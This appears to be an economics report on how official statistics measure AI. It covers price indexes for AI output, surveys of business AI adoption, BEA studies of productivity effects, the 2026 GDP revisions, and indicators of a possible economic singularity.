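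The estimated growth of total AI output also depends on how inference and training are weighted. The 2,290% rate is a simple average of their growth rates, which gives the faster-growing part more influence. A Fisher index would put growth at about 1,750%.

The same problem arises with inflation when prices rise very fast. Software was 5.1% of the basket of core goods in the Federal Reserve's preferred measure of inflation. Multiplying that weight by the 73% price rise gives an estimated contribution of 3.7 percentage points to core goods inflation. Barbarino and colleagues used a formula suited to BEA's index, which averages the weights of the two periods, and got 2.8 points.

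### Why agencies are cautious

According to Korinek and McKelvey, statistical agencies treat even a quality-adjusted price fall of 20–30% a year as an outlier. There is good reason to be careful with a fall of 90%, because a small error can have a large effect on measured growth. In the imaginary economy, if the price of AI fell by 80% rather than 90%, output rose tenfold instead of twentyfold, and the annual Fisher index shows growth of 0.54% instead of 1.04%.

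Agencies also want prices they can check against other evidence. In the September update, BEA stopped using the CPI for legal services because its recent movements were erratic and BEA could not corroborate them. A deflator based on one marketplace and a set of benchmark scores would also be hard to corroborate.

Changes to price indexes can also damage trust, because central banks use the indexes to set interest rates. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, in *美国要改“统计方法”了！华尔街* (2026), reported that Goldman Sachs expected the new software composite to lower annual core inflation for May by 0.05 to 0.1 percentage points. UBS complained that BEA had selectively revised indexes that were pushing inflation up and left alone others with known problems, including computer prices. Barbarino and colleagues had already identified the mismatch in the software index, so BEA had a sound reason to change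 it. But BEA had not disclosed the weights of the composite's three parts, which made it harder for outsiders to judge the accusation.

Caution can also make price indexes less accurate. Korinek and McKelvey cite a 1999 study which found that BLS had overstated annual telephone inflation by about 2.3 percentage points because it was slow to include cell phone service. Later research found that official indexes had also missed much of the fall in computer chip prices.

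BEA could test a deflator for AI in the separate AI account that its economists have proposed. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) want that account to follow the same practices as official GDP, which would rule out some of Korinek and McKelvey's assumptions. BEA could still publish AI output with several quality adjustments side by side, and a mistake in one of them would not affect the official GDP or inflation figures.

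## Surveys of AI use and the search for productivity effects

Statistical agencies ask businesses directly whether they use AI, because spending and price figures don't show how many do. In the US survey for the two weeks to November 1, 2026, 25.0% of employers said they had used AI. Spending and price figures also don't show whether AI makes businesses more productive, so economists have looked for an effect by comparing survey answers with industries' growth. The results so far depend heavily on how they define an AI-using industry.

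### The Census Bureau's two-week survey

The main US source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses with employees, excluding farms, and divides them into six panels. It contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questions once every 12 weeks for a year. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that only about 10% responded between November 2025 and February 2026. The Bureau still received around 117,000 responses, but even a sample this large is biased if businesses that use AI are more or less willing to respond than others.

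The Bureau has asked about AI since September 2023 and has changed the question twice. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) compares the wordings. Below, the rates for the first version come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), and the rates for the other two come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

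| Question used | What it covers | First rate | Last rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to autumn 2025 | AI "in producing goods or services" | 3.7% | About 10% |
| November 2025 to October 2026 | AI "in any of its business functions" | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| Since October 19, 2026 | "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI | 24.2% | 25.0% |

The first change nearly doubled reported use, but the effect varied by industry. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, shows that the reported rate rose by 159% in manufacturing and by 47% in professional services. A factory that used AI to write advertisements but not to make its products could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

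The second change followed a presidential order on what federal agencies should call AI. It seems to have made little difference to the national rate.

Changes in question wording can also make it impossible to check an apparent turning point. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart that seemed to show AI use among large companies falling from around 14% to 12%. Willison updated the chart a year later and found a rate of about 41%, but that figure came from the broader question. Use by large companies has clearly risen since early 2026, but nobody can tell from these data whether the 2025 dip was real.

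### Why estimates range from 18% to 78%

Allen compares three US surveys from the end of 2025.

| Survey | Who answers | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses | Share of firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Share of workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Share of workers whose employers use AI | 78% |

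Firm size explains part of the gap. Suppose an economy has nine firms with 10 employees each and one with 910, and only the large firm uses AI. The AI use rate is 10% if each firm counts equally, but 91% if firms are weighted by number of employees. Most US firms are small, while large firms employ most workers and are more likely to use AI.

Such differences in sampling and weighting are probably not the main reason for the range, though Allen considers them the most likely one. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the Census answers by employment, which raises the rate of AI use from 18% to 32%. That closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census and executive surveys. Much of the rest may depend on who answers and what they count as use. Executives may know about AI projects that other respondents have not heard of, and they may feel pressure to say that their company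 uses AI.

Results also depend on the period a question covers. In the survey of individuals, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, 35% had done so in the previous week, and 12% had used it daily. A Census Bureau survey of households in June 2025 asked about two months instead of two weeks. According to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), 57% of adults said someone in their household had used AI in that time, for work or anything else.

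Differences in survey design can also make comparisons between countries misleading. In June 2026, ONS found that 35% of UK businesses with at least 10 employees used AI, up from 12% in September 2023. The US rate at the same time was under 22%. But in surveys of workers, use is higher in the United States (43%) than in the UK (36%).

ONS's survey is voluntary and goes out every two weeks. It lists technologies, such as large language models and image processing, and counts a business that uses any of them, rather than asking about AI in general. A list may remind people of uses they would otherwise forget. The UK headline rate leaves out the smallest businesses, 28% of which used AI, compared with 49% of businesses with at least 250 employees. It also leaves out finance, one of the sectors that use AI most in the United States.

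Eurostat coordinates an annual survey of EU businesses with at least 10 employees, which also uses a list of AI technologies. In 2025, 20% of these businesses used AI, up from 13.5% in 2024. An annual survey is less useful for tracking a technology that spreads this quickly, but the common questions make it easier to compare EU countries.

### What a yes-or-no answer misses

An accountant who asks a chatbot to improve one letter and a software company whose AI agents write most of its code both count as users. Once a business has answered yes, its use of AI can grow a hundredfold without changing the adoption rate.

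Answers to more detailed questions suggest that most use was still limited in the first half of 2026. UK businesses that used AI had an average of 1.6 of the technologies on ONS's list, up from 1.4 in 2023. ONS added a question on the extent of use in June 2026, and only 10% of AI-using businesses with at least 10 employees said they used AI extensively. In the United States, Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI applied it in three or fewer areas, such as marketing or IT.

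Employers may not know about all the AI their staff use. Bonney and colleagues found workers using generative AI in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that reported using AI in a business function.

Payment records could provide the amounts that surveys lack. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, about twice the Census rate. The data appear to come from Ramp, a business payments company whose customers may be quicker than most to buy new software. Payment records also miss free tools, which the ONS found were among the most common ways for UK manufacturers and retailers to adopt AI.

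### BEA's search for effects on productivity

If AI makes businesses more productive, productivity should grow faster in industries that use it heavily than in the rest. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, tested this with the production account that BEA compiles with BLS. For 61 private industries from 1998 to 2023, the account divides output growth among capital, labor, intermediate inputs and total factor productivity (TFP), which is the growth that the inputs don't account for.

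Highfill and Samuels used Census Bureau surveys to measure how heavily industries used AI. They counted a company as a user if it reported any use, even a test. Consistent data existed only for 19 broad sectors, so they assigned each industry its sector's rate. They classed the top quarter of sectors in 2022 as AI-intensive: information, real estate and rental, professional services, management of companies, and education. A rate of only 7.1% of companies reporting AI use was enough to put a sector in this group. Almost a quarter of all companies that year said they didn't know whether they used AI.

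They then estimated this equation for each of 38 measures, including productivity, inputs and employment:

growth = industry effect + year effect + β × (1 for AI-intensive industries in 2022–2023, otherwise 0) + error

The industry effect captures an industry's usual growth, and the year effect captures whatever happened to all industries that year. β is the change in growth after 2021 in AI-intensive industries minus the change in the others.

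Average TFP growth rose from 0.75% to 2.01% a year in AI-intensive industries and fell from 0.47% to −0.41% in the other industries. The estimated effect is the difference between these two changes, about 2.1 percentage points a year, and is statistically significant.

About two-fifths of that effect therefore comes from a slowdown in industries that used little AI. For labor productivity, or output per hour, the share is over nine-tenths, because growth in AI-intensive industries rose only from 2.9% a year before 2022 to 3.0% afterwards, while growth in other industries fell from 1.2% to almost zero.

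Highfill and Samuels assume that other events affected both groups equally. This is doubtful for 2022 and 2023, when inflation surged, interest rates rose and spending patterns were still recovering from the pandemic. Farms, factories and restaurants probably felt these changes differently from law firms and software publishers. Nearly half of the "after" period also came before ChatGPT's release.

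Most industries that make AI are also in the AI-intensive group, and Highfill and Samuels could not separate them from industries that only use AI. In the 1990s, productivity gains came mainly from making computers, with little evidence of extra gains among the businesses that bought them.

### How one sector changes the result

Highfill and Samuels repeated the analysis using 2018 data instead of 2022 data to decide which sectors were AI-intensive, reasoning that early adopters might show effects first. The table gives both sets of estimates, in percentage points a year. A dagger marks those significant at the 5% level.

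| Measure | Ranked by 2022 use | Ranked by 2018 use |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | 2.15† | 0.91 |
| Contribution of labor | −0.76† | −0.86† |
| Contribution of capital | −0.46 | −0.42 |
| Contribution of intermediate inputs | −1.65† | −1.02 |
| Output | −0.72 | −1.39 |

The first four rows add up to the last. Under both rankings, output did not grow faster in AI-intensive industries than in the others. The estimated productivity advantage of AI-intensive industries comes from using fewer inputs, and only the reduction in labor is significant under both rankings.

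The top group of sectors is the same in both rankings, except that education replaces finance and insurance in 2022. This one change cuts the productivity estimate by more than half and makes it statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Under the 2022 ranking, employment of workers under 25 relative to those aged 25 to 44 grew about 2.2 points a year faster than it would have without the link to AI. Their relative hourly pay grew more slowly. The same was true of workers without a bachelor's degree compared with graduates. The result for young workers is not significant under the 2018 ranking, but the education result is. Highfill and Samuels caution against treating either as strong evidence of changing demand.

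AI-intensive industries also bought relatively fewer services from other businesses, which is hard to explain by AI alone. Rented AI is itself such a service, so AI could account for this result only if it saved these industries more on other services than it cost.

This kind of analysis would probably miss a moderate effect while it was happening. Given the uncertainty in the two TFP estimates, an effect would have to exceed roughly 1.3 to 2.1 points a year to be significant, and average TFP growth across all industries and years was only about 0.5%. Economists also have to choose the AI-intensive sectors before they know where AI will matter most. Education outranked finance in 2022, but by May 2026 about 34% of finance businesses used AI, one of the highest rates in the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

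More years of data should narrow the uncertainty. Highfill and Samuels also ask for surveys with more industry detail, the same questions each year and fewer "don't know" answers. A later BEA paper, *AI Utilization and Economic Performance* by Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, suggests that detail matters. It found that output after 2020 grew faster in state-level industries whose workers now report frequent AI use, a pattern that did not appear with the Census survey's industry-wide rates. But the paper measured AI use in 2025–2026 and output only up to 2024, so successful businesses may have been quicker to adopt AI.

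### Prices and expectations

*Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, April 2026) applied the same method to prices. It found that price growth in AI-intensive industries rose from 1.2% a year before 2022 to 2.3% afterward, while in other industries it rose from 2.2% to 5.6%. Price growth in AI-intensive industries therefore fell by 2.3 percentage points relative to other industries.

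The price result adds little independent support for the productivity result. In the production account,

growth in output price = contributions of input prices − TFP growth

Labor and materials prices contributed less in AI-intensive industries, but capital and services prices contributed more, so input prices together explain only about 0.2 of the 2.3 points. The other 2.1 points restate the earlier productivity estimate. If an industry's price index rises too slowly, the industry will seem both cheaper and more productive than it is.

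The price result also holds under the 2018 ranking. However, both rankings put only service sectors in the AI-intensive group, leaving all producers of food, fuel and manufactured goods in the other group during a surge in inflation.

Businesses' predictions have become a better guide to AI use, though not to its effects. BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that expected use was, on average, within 2 percentage points of actual use six months later. TechInformed gives examples from the underlying paper. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did.

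*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, also compares the reasons companies gave for using AI in 2016–2018 with what later happened in their industries. Productivity grew relatively faster in industries where more companies wanted to expand their range of products. Labor's contribution to growth did not fall significantly in industries where more companies wanted to automate work.

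### Why productivity might lag behind AI

Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effects on economy-wide productivity growth "appear to be small so far". US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute this mostly to factors that predate generative AI. They still expect large effects eventually.

A delay between the adoption of AI and measured productivity gains would not be unusual. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists then took about 13 years to agree that information technology had contributed substantially to growth. Statisticians spent some of that time improving the data, and BEA began counting software as investment.

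One possible reason for a delay is that businesses invest in ways the accounts don't record. Suppose a company has 100 employees and an output of $20 million. For a year, 10 of them redesign its work around AI and train the others, and output falls to $18 million. Recorded labor productivity drops by 10%, but it would have stayed the same if the accounts had counted the new way of working as an asset worth $2 million. When the 10 employees return to their normal work, output rises to $22 million and recorded productivity rises by 22%, to 10% above its starting level. Economists call this dip and rise the productivity J-curve.

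*The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, a Census Bureau working paper based on data on US manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, found that industrial AI reduced productivity and profits at first and brought gains later. The early losses were real declines in performance, not just a gap in the accounts. These findings may not apply to chatbots in offices, because the data predate ChatGPT and installing AI on a production line is probably more disruptive than giving office workers a chatbot.

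Statisticians may also credit AI's gains to the wrong industry or input. If they miss an improvement in an AI service, the businesses that buy it will seem more productive than they are, and the AI company will seem less productive than it is. Because these errors cancel out in GDP, they could distort a study of industries but would not explain weak national productivity.

Crediting gains to the wrong input can affect the national figure. If servers raise an industry's output, growth accounting attributes much of the gain to capital instead of TFP. In a June 8 blog post, Arora (2026) wrote that capital in the information industry was one of the largest contributors to US growth between 2021 and 2024. Economists who looked only at TFP would miss that contribution.

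### Shallow use and the evidence needed

A simpler explanation is that most businesses don't yet use AI enough to affect their productivity. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Although 69% of the firms used AI, the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

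If 41% of workers used AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, it would affect about 1.5% of all working hours. Even if AI made those hours a third more productive, output would rise by only 0.5%. This rough calculation would not hold if AI agents did much of the work unattended, because the hours people spent with AI would then be a poor measure of how much it produced. ONS is considering how to measure the use of AI agents.

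The executives' answers fit shallow use better than a J-curve, since businesses going through a costly reorganization should notice some loss of productivity. But small losses may be too hard for them to measure, and a few heavy users could follow a J-curve while most businesses have hardly begun.

To separate these explanations, economists need to follow the same businesses for several years and record each one's AI use, staff time spent reorganizing, and output. If a J-curve is the main reason, heavy users should spend a lot of staff time reorganizing and fall behind similar businesses before overtaking them. If use is too shallow, heavy users should already be ahead, but there should be too few of them to affect the national figure. To test whether the accounts credit the wrong industry, BEA would need data on each industry's AI spending and a price index that reflects AI's quality.

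Some data on how extensively firms use AI are beginning to appear. Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI more broadly performed better. This would be expected if shallow use limits the gains at other firms, but well-run firms may also adopt more AI. The Census Bureau's latest AI questions cover training and changes to workflows, though it has asked them in only one period. In the UK, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers the percentage of staff using AI, how often businesses use it and what they spend on it. Asking the same businesses these questions again would let researchers compare changes in AI use with later changes in output.

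## Publication delays and revisions

Surveys of AI use appear within weeks, but economists have to compare them with growth figures that BEA keeps revising for years. BEA publishes a first figure after weeks or months (publication delay), then takes another one to five years to replace its early estimates with fuller data (revision delay). When a new product does not fit the existing categories, statisticians may need a decade or more to change them (classification delay).

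### Software prices and third-quarter growth

BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), published on October 29, estimated that US GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4%. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), published on November 25, raised the figure to 4.3%, mainly because of higher estimates for investment and consumer spending.

BEA raised its software estimate mainly because of revised data on producer prices, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). A lower price estimate raises real investment even if businesses' spending in dollars stays the same. Brown (2026), however, in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, says the upward revision in third-quarter growth came partly from stronger business investment "fueled by the AI buildout and software investment".

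Lower prices account for about a third of the revision to real GDP growth. BEA raised its estimate of real growth by 0.9 percentage points and its estimate of current-dollar growth by 0.6 points, from 5.6% to 6.2%. Its estimate of consumer inflation did not change, so the lower prices must have been elsewhere, which is consistent with the change being in software investment.

The revision can also be split roughly by component. 牛 (2026), in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*, reports that the revision raised growth in consumer spending from 3.8% to 4.2% and growth in business equipment from 20.9% to 21.8%. Consumer spending is a little over two-thirds of GDP and equipment around 5%, so these changes added about 0.3 and 0.05 percentage points to GDP growth, and servers barely affected the revision. The same article says that software contributed 8.9 points to the 13.6% growth in intellectual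 property products. If software is about half of that group, it grew nearly 18%, compared with the 9.6% that Rainey reported from BEA's first estimate. If it is also about 2.5% of GDP, the change added about 0.2 points to GDP growth.

Late import data may also have had little effect on GDP. BEA estimates much of equipment investment by adding imports to domestic shipments and subtracting exports, so a higher import figure tends to raise both investment and the imports subtracted from GDP. Econbrowser shows that BEA lowered its estimate of semiconductor imports but raised its estimate for computers and semiconductors combined.

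The software figure could change again in the estimate due on December 23, because BLS revises producer prices for up to four months as companies submit late reports.

President Trump called the October figure "fake" and demanded an investigation. *Trump calls the pre-election GDP figures 'fake' and demands an investigation* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump suggested, without evidence, a conspiracy to publish the higher figure after the midterm elections. In October, BEA had announced the date of the November release. Brown (2026) writes in *Trump demands investigation into GDP data revisions* that the allegations could renew concerns about political interference in economic data.

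Revisions of this size are fairly common. Wolfers (2026), in *The Whole GDP Conspiracy Falls Apart on One Word. Maybe Two*, found revisions at least as large in 32 of the previous 239 quarters, or about 13%. The change in output is also small. If the economy produced $100 in the second quarter, the October estimate put third-quarter output at $100.84 and the November estimate put it at $101.06. But AI's estimated contribution to growth is only around 0.4 percentage points a year, so a revision of 0.9 points can easily hide it.

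### Revisions to earlier quarters

An unchanged total can hide revisions that offset each other. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at 1.5% on July 30, and BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) kept that figure in August. Between the two releases, the Census Bureau's Quarterly Services Survey raised the estimate of spending on hospitals and doctors, while revised retail data lowered the estimate of household spending on computers and similar equipment. New trade figures for June raised the estimate of imports, notably from Puerto Rico, which the accounts treat as foreign.

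On September 30, BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) raised second-quarter growth by 0.7 points to 2.2%. BEA published its annual update the same day, which introduced new source data, seasonal adjustments and methods at once. Growth in consumer spending and private fixed investment combined was revised from 4.2% to 4.6%. These categories make up about 85% of GDP, so they account for about half of the revision to GDP growth, and AI can account for only part of that half. The other half must have come from government spending, inventories and trade. BEA also lowered consumer inflation for the quarter from 5.3% to 5.0%, and its new price index for consumer software is one likely reason.

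| Quarter | Successive estimates of annualized growth | Causes of revision |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.4%, 0.7%, 0.5%, 0.2% | Lower exports, consumer spending, government spending and investment |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1.6% (second estimate), 2.1%, 2.5% | Lower imports, then the annual update |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.5%, 1.5%, 2.2% | The annual update |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.4%, 4.3% | Lower software prices and higher consumer spending |

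BEA (2026) first estimated GDP growth of 1.4% for the end of 2025, then halved the estimate to 0.7% a month later. BEA's technical notes explain that part of the revision came from software investment, which it lowered based on new data from the Quarterly Services Survey. BEA also lowered its estimate of spending on buildings, mainly factories rather than data centers. The largest cut to exports was in charges for the use of intellectual property, which can include payments for American technology.

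Revisions can turn a reported contraction into growth. BEA once reported that the economy shrank at a 0.6% rate in the first quarter of 2025, but Brown's chart of current figures shows growth of 0.1%. Average growth in the first half of that year has been revised from 1.6% to about 2%. If technology investment still contributed 1.5 percentage points, its share of growth would be about 73%, not the 92% that Furman calculated at the time.

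### Following one dollar of AI spending

Suppose an American company spends on a data center in mid-August 2026, including the building, imported servers and software. The table shows when each part of the statistical system records the spending. Dates after 2026 assume that BEA keeps to this year's timetable and its usual five years between comprehensive updates.

| Release | Date | Time since the purchase | What it adds |
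|---|---|---|---|
| Early monthly trade figures | Late September 2026 | 6 weeks | Imports of capital goods as a group |
| Monthly construction spending | Early October 2026 | 7 weeks | Work on data center buildings |
| Advance GDP estimate | October 29, 2026 | 11 weeks | First figures for software and equipment, partly projected |
| Second GDP estimate | November 25, 2026 | 15 weeks | Services survey and fuller data for September |
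| Third GDP estimate, with industry tables | December 23, 2026 | 4 months | Value added by industry |
| Annual update | September 2027 | 13 months | New methods and seasonal adjustments, some annual data |
| Fixed assets tables | October 2027 | 14 months | Which industries own the new assets |
| Comprehensive update | 2028 | 2 years | New definitions and revised levels |
| Annual survey and tax data for 2026 | September 2029 | 3 years | Detailed reports from businesses |

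The fastest trade figures have too little detail to identify AI-related goods. The early report for October 2026 put the goods deficit at $149.5 billion, up from $135.1 billion in September. Imports of capital goods rose, but Econbrowser could not determine how much of the increase came from computers.

When BEA prepares an advance GDP estimate, it lacks complete construction and trade data for the last month of the quarter. It also lacks the Quarterly Services Survey, which covers software publishers and computer services. BEA fills these gaps with projections from earlier months and with other indicators. These estimates are least reliable when spending changes direction, because a projection based on a boom will normally show the boom continuing.

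The industry tables break down output by the industry that produced it. For the second quarter of 2026, they list the information industry among the leading contributors to growth. Real gross output in private service industries grew at a 6.0% rate while their value added grew at a 2.5% rate, so these industries used more inputs per dollar of value added. Rented AI could be one of those inputs, but so could advertising or legal advice.

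After the third estimate, BEA normally does not revise a quarter's figures until the next annual update. The 2026 update covered every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026 (BEA 2026). Its corporate tax data ended in 2023, and BEA said that even preliminary data for 2024 would not be available. The accounts therefore still record companies' 2024 purchases without corporate tax data for that year.

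BEA takes even longer to incorporate the Economic Census, which covers nearly all businesses every five years. It used the 2017 census for its comprehensive update in 2023. On the same schedule, it would use the 2022 census in 2028 and the 2027 census, the first to cover a year that began after ChatGPT's release, in about 2033.

### Missing surveys and missing prices

BEA's timetable depends on source data arriving on time, and some recent data came late. The Census Bureau has merged several annual surveys, including those of services, retailers and manufacturers, into the Annual Integrated Economic Survey. It began releasing results for 2023 in summer 2025, but the detail BEA needed came too late for that year's annual update. BEA's estimates for 2023, when businesses first bought generative AI in large amounts, therefore did not include the survey's detailed results until September 2026.

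For the 2026 update, BEA planned to use the survey's growth rates rather than its levels. If the survey showed software sales rising by 5%, from $400 billion to $420 billion, and BEA's own figure was $380 billion, BEA would raise its figure by 5% to $399 billion. This prevents the new survey from causing a sudden jump in the series, but any error in the old level remains until a comprehensive update. Where the new survey was not comparable with the old ones, BEA planned to rely mainly on monthly and quarterly surveys. BEA based its early estimates on much the same data, so the annual update provides little independent check on them for those series.

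BEA may also get less information about software from the new survey. The Census Bureau proposed removing the questions on software investment and finance leases from survey year 2025 onward. In an October 2025 comment, the Foundation for American Innovation accepted the goal of shortening the form but argued that the Bureau should keep at least one question on total software spending. Its suggested question combines software that companies book as an asset with software they book as an expense. Combining them would not in itself be a problem for BEA, which applies its own test of service life, but BEA would need a separate figure for short subscriptions to tell how much of the total was investment.

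The think tank's proposed question on AI spending has a similar problem because it combines subscriptions, purchases and in-house development into one total. Its optional follow-up questions would help by covering usage-based fees and the cost of developing models separately. The think tank suggested testing the questions in the 2026 survey and adding them fully in 2027. If the results were delayed as long as those for 2023, answers for 2027 would reach the GDP accounts in September 2030.

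The government shutdown of October and November 2025 also delayed so much source data that BEA (2025) replaced the advance and second estimates for the third quarter of 2025 with one initial estimate in December. This first figure came almost three months after the quarter ended, instead of one month. BEA (2026) published an updated estimate in January. The advance estimate for the fourth quarter did not appear until February 20, and BEA moved the third estimate for that quarter from March 27 to April 9.

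BLS collected no consumer prices for October 2025, so BEA had to estimate them. Revisions can improve the estimation method but cannot supply the missing prices, because shop prices must be recorded at the time, whereas companies can report their spending later. The effect on AI statistics was probably small, because consumer prices affect estimates of household software spending more than estimates of business investment, and one month has little effect on a year's growth.

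### Software before and after 1999

The main problem with measuring software in the 1990s was its classification, which more surveys would not have solved. BEA counted a program as investment if it came bundled with a computer, but as an intermediate cost if a business bought it separately. It also left out programs that businesses wrote for themselves. The 1993 edition of the international standard recommended counting software as a fixed asset, and BEA did so in its comprehensive update of October 1999.

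BEA revised its published figures back to 1959. The update raised the level of GDP. It also raised growth in the 1990s, because spending on software was rising faster than the rest of the economy. As a simplified example, suppose GDP without the newly counted software starts at $100 and grows by 3% a year, while the software starts at $1 and grows by 13% a year. After six years, GDP is $119.4 under the old rule and $121.5 under the new one, and average annual growth is 3.1% instead of 3.0%.

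Recorded output per hour also grew faster, because the same employees were now counted as producing more. The old rule had therefore caused part of the weakness economists had seen in the productivity figures. But the change does not explain why productivity growth accelerated after 1995, because BEA applied the new treatment to earlier years too.

BEA now treats businesses' AI subscriptions much as it treated separately bought software before 1999. The case for changing this is weaker than it was for software, because a company uses up a month's subscription within the month, whereas it could use a purchased program for years. A change would be easier to justify for long contracts, or if businesses used AI services to build lasting assets that BEA failed to record.

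New rules take years to affect published figures. The United States began counting software as investment in 1999, six years after the 1993 international standard, and R&D in 2013, five years after the 2008 standard. Data will probably not be counted as an asset until 2029 or 2030. The full delay can exceed a decade because economists and statisticians also spend years agreeing on each standard.

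In *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, slides from April 2026, Jarmin (2026) of the Census Bureau compares AI with the arrival of computers and online commerce in the 1990s and says of the statistical system, "we weren't ready then". Jarmin argues that the system is in much better shape now. Since 2000 the Bureau has built databases that follow businesses and jobs over time, moved its surveys online, and learned during the pandemic to change its questions quickly.

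These improvements have mainly shortened publication delays. The Census Bureau added questions about AI to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey in September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT, and it can change the survey's questions within weeks. BEA cannot change the definition of investment that quickly without making US GDP harder to compare with earlier US figures and with other countries' GDP.

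## Official statistics as a warning of transformative AI

Economists who want to describe the past can tolerate slow changes to definitions, but these are a bigger problem for governments that hope to use official figures to see transformative AI coming. A useful warning system would give people enough time to act, rarely miss a real transformation, and rarely raise a false alarm.

### Speed, misses and false alarms

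Improving a warning in one of these respects usually makes it worse in another. Suppose annual productivity growth normally varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Economists sound the alarm once average growth since the arrival of AI is two standard errors above the old average. An AI boost then typically takes this long to stand out:

years = (2 × normal variation ÷ AI's boost to annual growth)²

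A boost of 0.5 points takes 16 years to detect, a boost of 1 point takes four, and a boost of 2 points takes one. If economists lowered the threshold to one standard error, they could detect the 0.5-point boost in about four years. But chance alone would then produce a false detection about one time in six, instead of one in 44.

GDP would be a reliable sign of a very large change. If growth jumped from 2% to 20% a year, BEA's first estimate would show it about a month after the quarter ended, and a revision of 0.9 points, like the one in November 2026, would be too small to hide it. But by then AI would already be transforming the economy. Data center construction and server imports would rise earlier, but they also rise when investors are merely optimistic. The Census Bureau's survey of AI use provides results quickly, but adoption can climb for years without any transformation.

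How early a warning has to come depends on how long the response takes. A central bank can change interest rates within weeks, whereas new laws and training programs can take years.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked in official US data for signs of an approaching "singularity", which the paper dates to the point when economic growth passes 20% a year. The paper's model uses this relationship:

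output growth = capital's share × growth in effective capital + labor's share × growth in labor

Effective capital includes additional machines and improvements in their quality. Suppose it grows by 10% a year and the workforce stays the same size. Output then grows by 4% a year if capital receives 40% of income, and by 8% if it receives 80%.

The outcome depends on how easily computers and software can replace labor. If they can do so easily, capital's share of income keeps rising as computers improve, and faster growth pays for more capital, which speeds up growth again. If they can't, labor remains a bottleneck, and even extremely cheap computing eventually makes little difference to growth.

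Nordhaus proposed six tests. In 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updated three of them and dropped the rest.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labor | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to estimate regularly |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
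| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped because the ratio could eventually fall |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive | Mild to strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Unmeasured gains appear as productivity growth outside the technology industries | Negative | Dropped for lack of regular estimates |

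The two positive results still implied a distant singularity. Capital's share of income was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, which would take it to 80% around 2100. Information capital would need more than a century to reach 80% of all capital.

Those dates are the weakest part of the analysis, because extending a past trend assumes there will be none of the acceleration that the tests are supposed to detect. In Nordhaus's simulation, with capital improving by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive only after about 70 years, so an economy in the early decades of that path could fail several of the tests. A commenter on the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepted the results as evidence against a singularity soon, but still gave one a meaningful probability.

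The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators, including electricity generation and interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer. It simulates how each indicator would have varied if it had stayed around its 2010 level. The lab counts a current value above at least 80% of the simulations as mild evidence of transformation, and one above at least 95% as strong evidence. In July 2026, six indicators were neutral, four were mild and two were strong. Real interest rates had moved from neutral to mild since May.

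If nothing had changed and the 12 indicators were unrelated, chance would put between two and three of them in the mild or strong categories. Six were in those categories, which is clearly more, but AI may not be the reason. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and R&D in business assets. Both have continued long upward trends, and because the method compares them with 2010, a steady, long-running trend can get the top rating without speeding up.

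The four mild indicators are real interest rates, electricity generation, computing equipment's share of all equipment, and software's share of software and R&D. All four could rise during an investment boom whether or not the investment paid off. Growth in output and productivity, which a boom alone would less easily explain, was neutral.

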